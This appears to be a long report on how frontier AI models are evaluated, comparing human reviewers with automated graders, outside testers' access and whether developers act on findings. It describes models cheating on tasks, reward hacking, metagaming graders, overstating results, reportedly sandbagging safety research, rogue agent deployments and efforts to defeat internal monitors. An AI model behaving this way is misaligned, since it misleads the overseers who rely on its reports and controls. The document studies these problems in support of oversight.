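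More careful reading would not have settled how to score the cheating attempts, because reviewers could see only that the model had cheated, not whether it could have done the tasks honestly. Scoring an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that it most needed. The review was still worth doing, because without it METR would have had a figure of more than 270 hours and no reason to doubt the model's honesty.

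METR's measure has also become more sensitive to other choices as models complete more of its tasks. METR (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

Some work can't be scored automatically, so people have to grade it. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, human evaluators compare each piece of work by an AI system with one that a paid professional produced for the same project. In results relayed by Human Progress, they judged Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 16.1% of projects, about twice the share for Claude Opus 4.8. Human judgment also matters in software, where a program can pass all its tests and still be too messy to use. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their software work as a whole than when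 it used automatic checks.

### People who judge whether the evidence is enough

OpenAI's guidance for outside testers distinguishes an *evaluation*, which is a particular test, from an *assessment*, which is a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may draw on interviews and internal documents as well as scores, and no formula determines how much weight each should get.

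METR had to make such a judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no time-horizon estimate it trusted, but still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The argument is reasonable, but less convincing to someone who expects a sudden break in the trend.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, applied the same kind of judgment to the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR asked whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It drew on benchmarks, open-ended challenges, incidents that the companies had reported privately, and the absence of evidence where it would have expected some. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies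 and to artificial demonstrations of bad behavior, though another assessor could weigh the same evidence differently. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

Outside reviewers can also examine an argument that the developer has already written. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's case about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text and thought it mostly presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. Anthropic revised the document during the review. METR reviewed both versions and promised to update its review if changes to the public text affected its opinions.

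For now, people seem to be better than models at designing evaluations. In tests that METR published in November 2026, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

The main problem with expert judgment is that outsiders often can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were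 quite unsure how to combine it. METR disclosed the redactions and described what it could of the missing evidence, but readers still have to trust its interpretation.

That trust depends partly on who pays and who controls publication. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and reviews, though companies give it free access to their models. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

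### Where human work falls short

Reviewers disagree, and simple agreement rates can understate how much. Suppose two people each mark 10% of a model's attempts as cheating, and their verdicts match on 90% of all attempts. Then both marked the same 5% of attempts, and each marked another 5% that the other did not, so they agreed on only a third of the attempts that at least one of them marked. If each had marked 10% at random, their verdicts would still have matched on about 82% of attempts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement.

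A clear definition of cheating helps. METR defines it as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. People could still disagree about whether a model cheated if it found a file that nobody meant it to see and that the instructions didn't mention.

People also get tired. Someone who reads logs all day will eventually skim, and may miss a shortcut that takes up a few lines out of thousands. Experimental subjects tire too. In Hong's trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures.

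Experts are scarce, and longer tasks need more of their time. If a professional charges $100 an hour, having three people complete a 40-hour task costs $12,000 and gives METR three completion times to average. One of AISI's long model runs cost about $10. METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used for GPT-5.4. In its November update, it added tasks that would take people far longer, but many human comparisons at that length would be very expensive. METR also doesn't have the staff to measure every model. In May 2026, its public list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

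The schedule is probably the hardest problem to solve with money. If someone had begun an eight-week laboratory trial on the day of OpenAI's first warning about Astra, the last session would have been about a month after the model's launch. Hiring more participants would have increased the trial's statistical power but not shortened it, because it takes time for cells to grow and novices to learn.

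A slow trial can make quick tests more informative. Hong's participants used models whose benchmark scores were already public, so researchers now have some idea of how much models with those scores help people. The trial is also decent evidence about a new model that scores no higher. But if a new model scores much higher, as Astra did, the developer can't rely on the trial and has to start another or assume the worst.

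### When a human role is only a signature

Suppose a language model grades 1,000 attempts and sends Omar, an engineer, a table of scores an hour before a release meeting. Omar reads the table and approves it. The company can truthfully report that a person reviewed the results. But if the grader had counted 200 cheating attempts as successes, Omar would have approved the table anyway, because nothing in it could have revealed the mistake.

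A good way to judge any human role is to ask whether the person had the evidence, skill and time to notice if the automatic result was wrong, and whether noticing would have changed the published conclusion. METR's reviewers read what GPT-5.4 had done, and the estimate fell by more than half. When Astra broke into a browser, OpenAI's experts noticed that the build lacked some of the usual protections and made the model try again on the real build. Omar fails the first test, and even a careful reviewer fails the second if the company is free to leave their objections out of its report.

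If access to a model had doubled a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks in Hong's trial, the trial would still have found no significant difference 64% of the time. The participants' results therefore gave little evidence about an effect of that size, although they were good evidence against a much larger one.

A reviewer who never overturns a result is harder to assess, because there may have been nothing to overturn. An evaluator can test the reviewer by secretly including attempts known to involve cheating. If the reviewer approves all of them, the review has added only formal approval. If the reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the evaluator can also estimate how much cheating the review missed. At that rate, finding 40 genuine cases would suggest that there were about 50 in total.

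## Whether automated testing can replace human evaluators

Software already does most of the routine work in an evaluation. It gives the model each task, records what the model does and, if the task has a checkable answer, computes the score. For example, when a model attacks a practice network, a program can confirm that it reached the target file. People mostly make judgments, such as whether an answer is dangerous or whether a model cheated. The dispute about automation is over how many of those judgments a language model can make instead.

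### The case for automation

The best argument for automation is that it makes some rigorous tests practical. Reading the 30,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 25 people five weeks. Five hundred copies of a language model, each taking a minute per trial, would finish in an hour. A developer who insists on human reading has to accept weaker claims about rare failures.

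Automatic graders are also more consistent over time. An evaluator can apply the same model and instructions to every new release, and can regrade last year's transcripts if the instructions change. A human panel loses members, and its standards drift. A language model may also grade the same transcript differently each time, but an evaluator can easily measure this by grading every transcript twice.

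Human experts also struggle to keep up with releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which leaves little time for an eight-week laboratory trial. But experts can finish shorter evaluations in time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit got access to the new model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. SecureBio found that an early version with OpenAI's outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio kept pace partly because it relied heavily on benchmarks, which let software do the repetitive work.

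### How a model tests another model

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model helps with dangerous requests. She first writes a rubric defining what counts as a pass or a failure. For each of the model's answers, a program builds a prompt containing the rubric, the request and the answer, and sends it to a second model, the *grader*. The grader usually writes a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, such as one word or a score out of 100. The program extracts the verdict and adds it to the total. Some evaluators use several graders and take the majority verdict.

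She also needs to compare the grader with people. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots and similar machines respond to risks, describes a fairly thorough comparison. Two experts independently scored 400 responses, checking for instance whether each one identified the source of the risk and chose a suitable next action. They then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared several model graders with the agreed verdicts. GPT-5 came closest. The experts had passed 193 responses and failed 207, so a grader that gave the same verdict every time would have agreed with them only about half the time.

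An automated testing agent invents the tests as well as running them. A person gives it a brief, such as finding out whether a model hides its mistakes from users. The agent makes up a situation, writes the user's messages and the output of any tools, and reads each of the model's replies before deciding what to try next. If one approach fails, it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A grader then scores the finished conversations, so people can review the worst ones first.

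Other agents look for faults in the tests themselves. Bespoke Labs, which publishes AI benchmarks, uses one to search tasks and transcripts for reward hacking. The company reports that the agent has found problems in several widely used benchmarks, and the company has promised to publish the details. If an agent reports that a task's files contain the answer, a person can open the files and check. If the agent finds nothing, the test might still have faults that a better agent would have found.

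### How well graders agree with people

Automated graders agree with people fairly well on ordinary material. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Two graders each matched about 82% of 320 human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Both did worst at labeling what happened to the disputed claim, which is also where the two human annotators agreed least. A better grader might not help much there, because the categories may be unclear.

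High agreement can hide serious mistakes when failures are rare. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two automatic graders agreed on 361 of 400 responses to harmful requests, or 90%. But the first grader marked 62 responses unsafe, and the second called 26 of those safe. A program that marked everything safe would have agreed with the first grader 84.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.59. The researchers' reading suggested that the second grader set a higher bar for calling something unsafe, so the disagreement doesn't show which grader was right.

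*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a worse case. A human author labeled 11 of 54 outputs as risky, and the grader identified none of them. It still agreed with the author on 72% of the outputs, less than the 80% it would have achieved by never reporting a risk. This was a small pilot with one person's labels, so it is weak evidence about the best graders. But it shows why evaluators should report a grader's *recall*, the share of real failures it catches, as well as its overall agreement.

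The choice of grader can reverse a study's conclusion. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a patch meant to make modified open-weight models safer. Three graders all agreed on only 22% of items. For some of the smaller models, the patch appeared to help or harm depending on the grader. The researchers used the majority verdict and treated the size of the improvement as approximate.

*FUSE* (2026) provides the most relevant comparison of automated and expert grading for dangerous capabilities. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts from tests of models' defenses and 50 responses from tests of harmfulness, without knowing which model had produced them or how the automated grader had rated them. On the defense transcripts, the grader understated the danger most in the cases the experts considered worst. The researchers therefore rely on the grader to compare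 models but not to measure how dangerous any one model is.

This is a problem for safety frameworks, because a grader can put ten models in the right order and still place one on the wrong side of a threshold. Human graders have a similar problem. The three experts gave the defense transcripts average scores of 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2, so a developer who hired only the third might have reached a different conclusion.

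### Whether models can judge research

People also have to decide which test is worth running and whether a surprising result means anything. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences the researchers held with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

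Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human score is somewhat inflated because the benchmark includes only cases on which people were likely to agree. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and giving the researchers more time and Fable 5 more tokens and web access might raise both scores. Fable 5 already scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have paid too much attention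 to how directly each one answered it.

Results from other fields are mixed. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite broader analyses in which models judge experiments better than human experts do. TASTE is therefore decent evidence that the models tested were poor at one kind of judgment under tight limits, but it doesn't prove that models lack research judgment in general.

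Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's work and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

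In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low for the models it was testing that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader that checked each run would have correctly recorded that no answer came back. The mistake was in interpreting the results, so someone had to ask why so many runs had failed.

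*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports the November round. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatically scored benchmarks.

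TASTE and Epoch's study are better evidence about how well models can design tests and interpret the results than about how well they can check transcripts, which neither study measures. Judging which research proposal is best is partly a matter of opinion, and it may be years before anyone knows which opinion was right. But whether a model copied a hidden answer is a fact, and the log usually contains the evidence. A model could therefore be very bad at choosing research projects and still be excellent at finding copied answers.

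### The circularity objection

An automated grader may have the same flaws as the model it is grading. If both have learned that a wrong laboratory step is correct, the grader will accept the wrong answer, and running the test another 10,000 times will repeat the mistake.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this effect. Researchers gave small models a harmless habit involving either Italian food or submarines. They also built "oracles", models that put another model's internal activity into words so that an investigator can look for hidden behavior. An oracle with the submarine habit scored about 0.03 at detecting that habit in other models, while the Italian-food oracle and one with neither habit both scored about 0.7. The Italian-food oracle was likewise the worst at detecting the Italian-food habit. Oracles work differently from ordinary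 graders, and these models were tiny by current standards, but the experiment is good evidence that a shared habit can cause a blind spot.

Graders may also favor their own work, as the models did in Epoch's study. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. Similarly, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents trying to invent a training method overstated their results after achieving at most 15% of the improvement that a human-designed method had produced.

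A model under test can also tailor its answers to the grader. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's impression, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. More worryingly, the model doing the testing might underperform on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that Astra has done this in safety research. If it has, a developer would be unwise to let Astra test its successor unsupervised.

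The simplest reply from defenders of automation is to use a grader from a different company. In the experiment with the oracles, a model without the habit caught it. But the benefit depends on how much the graders' mistakes overlap. If two graders each miss 10% of failures, only 1% will get past both when their mistakes are independent, but the full 10% will when they miss the same ones. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the share that gets past both is probably somewhere between 1% and 10%.

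Agreement between automatic graders can't settle whether they can replace human evaluators. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of whether chatbots notice time-sensitive dangers, automatic graders agreed on 952 of 986 responses. The researchers note that this measures consistency. They had a person separately check 144 responses, which is a better way to find mistakes that the graders share.

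Human checkers can save time by reading only the cases on which automated graders disagree. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that used models to classify research papers, people reviewed 34 cases in which two models disagreed about one label and sided with the main model in 29. But this method misses cases where both models made the same mistake.

Evaluators can find some of those by planting known faults among the transcripts, as they would to test a human reviewer. This works well for familiar faults but is less informative about kinds of cheating nobody has thought of, because nobody can plant them.

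People share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same field. The circularity objection is strongest when a single model or a group of closely related models does all the judging, and much weaker when a program can check the result directly or people regularly inspect a random sample.

### How much a spot check reveals

Suppose an automated grader has marked 10,000 answers, 1,000 as unsafe and 9,000 as safe. People grade 200 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the automated grades, and find that the grader got 10 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, which would mean about 500 wrong grades in the whole set.

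The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of roughly 2% to 8%. This shortcut is slightly off when there are few errors, and the more accurate Wilson interval gives 2.7% to 9.0%, or about 270 to 900 wrong grades. Halving the width of that range would take a sample about four times as large.

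At ten minutes each, the 200 checks take 33 hours, while reading all 10,000 answers would take almost 1,700 hours. Checking the sample is a better use of people's time if the goal is to estimate the overall error rate.

However, the overall error rate does not distinguish false alarms from missed failures, so a grader that is right 95% of the time may still miss more than a fifth of the failures. Suppose the grader marked 20 answers in the sample unsafe and 180 safe, and that its 10 errors were 6 false alarms and 4 unsafe answers that it passed. Scaled up to the full set, those errors become 300 false alarms and 200 missed failures. The full set then contains about 900 unsafe answers, of which the grader caught 700, or 78%.

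The estimate of 200 missed failures is also very rough, with a 95% interval of about 80 to 500, because it comes from just four cases. A developer who worries mainly about missed failures should have people read more of the answers marked safe.

Random checks are poor at finding very rare failures. If the grader passed 5 catastrophic answers among the 10,000, a sample of 200 would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. Planted faults and deliberate attacks are more useful. The evaluator also needs to repeat the check for each new model, since a grader that judged the last model's answers accurately may be more easily fooled by the next model's.

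### What can be automated now

Developers can safely automate running tests, repeating old ones and scoring results that a program can check. People still need to look for broken tasks and reward hacking, as METR's correction of GPT-5.4's time horizon showed. Developers can also let agents search for attacks and broken tasks, provided that people confirm their findings and don't treat a search that finds nothing as proof of safety.

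A model can do the first reading of transcripts if the evaluator has measured its recall on the kind of failure in question. People should then read the cases it flags and a random sample of the rest. Validated graders are good enough for many comparisons between models. They are less suitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, particularly if the model's score is close to it.

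Current models should not make the final judgment about what a test measures, whether an odd result comes from a faulty setup, or whether the evidence justifies a release. An automated grader also cannot replace the novices in an uplift trial, because the trial measures what those people manage to do. These limits may not last long. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

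## How much testing developers do in practice

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. For o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its testing more efficient.

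Developers continue to endorse outside testing. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that independent assessments play a "critical role" in AI safety, and repeated this in its May 2026 guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that these assessments be rigorous and secure, but only "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is.

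Developers still do most of the published testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. These figures only roughly indicate how much work outsiders do, because a quick benchmark run counts the same as a month of attacks by experts.

### Days instead of weeks

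In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with unreleased models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also said that several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage.

A cap like this can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 100 hacking tasks five times each, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. The runs could use up to 25 billion tokens, which would take almost nine days at 2 million tokens a minute, or about five weeks if the evaluator shared that limit equally with three other testers. An evaluator with one week would have to cut the number of tasks, the number of repeats or the token budget, and a model with a smaller budget can fail tasks it could otherwise complete.

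Axios doesn't say how many testers complained or which models they meant, so its report can't show how common the problem is. But some documented cases are similar. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) says AISI got access to an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025. Anthropic released the model a week later. SecureBio had more time with GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, delivering its final report three working weeks after getting access.

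The usual standard for testing time comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. If an outside team had begun a 20-day test of GPT-6 Astra on the day of OpenAI's first warning, it would have finished on the day of the launch.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually use their existing tools to find obvious problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, they rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a failed run. This is a serious limitation when a model has a new ability, because existing tests may not measure it.

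Besides causing delay, longer tests can miss late changes to a model. A developer often keeps making changes until shortly before release, so evaluators who start 20 days early may test something rather different from what the public gets. Starting later gives them a version closer to the final one but less time to study it. A developer could give evaluators early access and then let them check the final version too, but that takes more of everyone's time.

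### What outside testers get to see

Besides the time evaluators get, Charnock and colleagues consider what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. They propose three levels of access, which they match to the standards in the EU code.

| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning, with filters and refusals on or off | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
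| AL2 | All of AL1, plus train the model further and see the probabilities behind its output | All of AL1, plus a detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus examine and change the model's internal workings | All of AL2, plus internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | A release decision that depends on the result |

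The token probabilities available at AL2 are useful for studying rare behavior. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who can only ask questions may need tens of thousands of attempts to see it, but one who can see the probability of each token can multiply them to calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only for answers the evaluator has thought of.

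Further training shows whether a model has an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Access to the model's internal workings may reveal that it is concealing something. Such access matters more now that models often recognize tests, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need it.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed model with full access to its internals, and no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 working days for testing. A one-week test falls short of even AL1. The researchers used public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. Companies have since agreed to some longer testing periods.

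Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Someone who sees enough output probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. An evaluator who finds a way past the safeguards has something a criminal would want, and a version of the model without refusals is dangerous if someone malicious gets it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

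Charnock and colleagues think the companies could offer AL2 today. Evaluators can work remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can give them temporary accounts, record what they do, or have them work on site. These measures make theft of the whole model much less likely. They protect less well against an evaluator who remembers how an attack worked, so developers also need confidentiality agreements and some trust in the people involved. The measures also take staff time, which is scarce in the weeks before a launch.

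RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on discussions with 39 experts, matches types of access to their risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to make private benchmarks easier to trust. Such tools may eventually make deep access much less risky. For now, the developer chooses which risks to accept and is also harmed if secrets leak.

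### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious outside assessment so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

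METR examined the companies' practices as well as their models, and it didn't tie the work to any product launch, so it could study dangers that arise before release. For example, a company's own agents can misbehave while they write its code or run its experiments, and a test of the finished product comes too late to prevent that.

METR sorted its evidence on rogue deployments into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026, agents could plausibly start only small and fragile rogue deployments. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

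The companies had no right to approve the final publication. This gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy.

METR wrote each of the four companies a private report, and the company then decided which confidential facts METR could publish. A company could also leave the project without public notice at any time before it approved its material. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and left, the published report would look the same, so readers can't treat the four companies as a fair sample of the industry.

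METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important enough, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes don't seem to undermine its main finding about the industry, but they make the report a poor guide to which company is safest.

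### Reviews of a developer's own case

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. This is much less reassuring than "low risk" suggests, because an argument based on limited ability gets weaker with each new model.

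Anthropic also showed METR examples that it had left out of the published report, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that access improves outside review. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the examples and publish an unfavorable verdict.

Outsiders have also tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. In work METR published two days later, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic.

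### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this could help because outside tests usually examined the final version of a model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened earlier in development, and they reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal agents.

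An embedded evaluator can watch training and ask the staff what they have noticed. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that a promise to embed evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. An evaluator could spend months in a company's offices and learn nothing that helps the public judge its models. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's version of the promise will produce meaningful oversight.

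OpenAI's version is the easiest to examine because the company and its assessors have published many of the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four organizations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and check whether anyone would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

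Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will analyze what happens inside the models. This brings OpenAI closer to giving outsiders the deep access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

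Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. He points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that assessors get access to selected materials for an agreed purpose, while an employee can follow any lead. If the explanation for a strange result lies in a training run outside the agreement, an Apollo researcher may have to ask permission to see it.

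Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are missing, Apollo can't report the engineer's remark, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection, though readers wouldn't learn what the problem was.

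### Whether companies act on the findings

Giving evaluators good access is of little use if nothing changes afterwards. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to check whether anything does. It covers 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identifies 1,120 separate findings.

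They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could matter for safety under the developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific public response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no response proportionate to the problem.

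Companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the findings. A fix counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding, so a developer that fixed a fault without announcing it would count as not responding. Companies may also have had good reasons to reject some findings, or may have already replaced the model.

But secret repairs would have to be very common for the results to be reassuring. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would still be unaddressed, or 43% of the total. Outsiders also can't check a secret repair. Stephen Casper, who led the study, also helped propose the access levels and called for deeper access, so he isn't neutral. The definitions are strict but clear, and a company that disagrees could publish its responses.

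Companies sometimes act quickly on evaluators' findings. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, and it gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused requests the model had previously answered. In both cases, evaluators had found a specific failure that OpenAI could reproduce and fix before launch. A finding that a model might deceive people in some situations is harder to act on, because the developer may not know how to fix the problem.

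The researchers documented some effect on government policy for just 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

### How independent the evaluators are

A company that lets outsiders test its models can usually stop. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that CAISI's agreements with developers were voluntary, companies could leave at any time, and CAISI had no authority to delay a release. When access is optional, a company can also refuse it, as Anthropic did when it denied AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

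Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought the short testing windows and limited connections resulted from this. An evaluator who publicly complains about getting only four days may lose access next time. In its account of its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged making concessions to keep the companies involved, which supports his point.

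Payment can create the same pressure. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some outside evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help assess. OpenAI offers payment that doesn't depend on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to annoy the client. METR avoids this by refusing developers' money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, but it still depends on developers for access.

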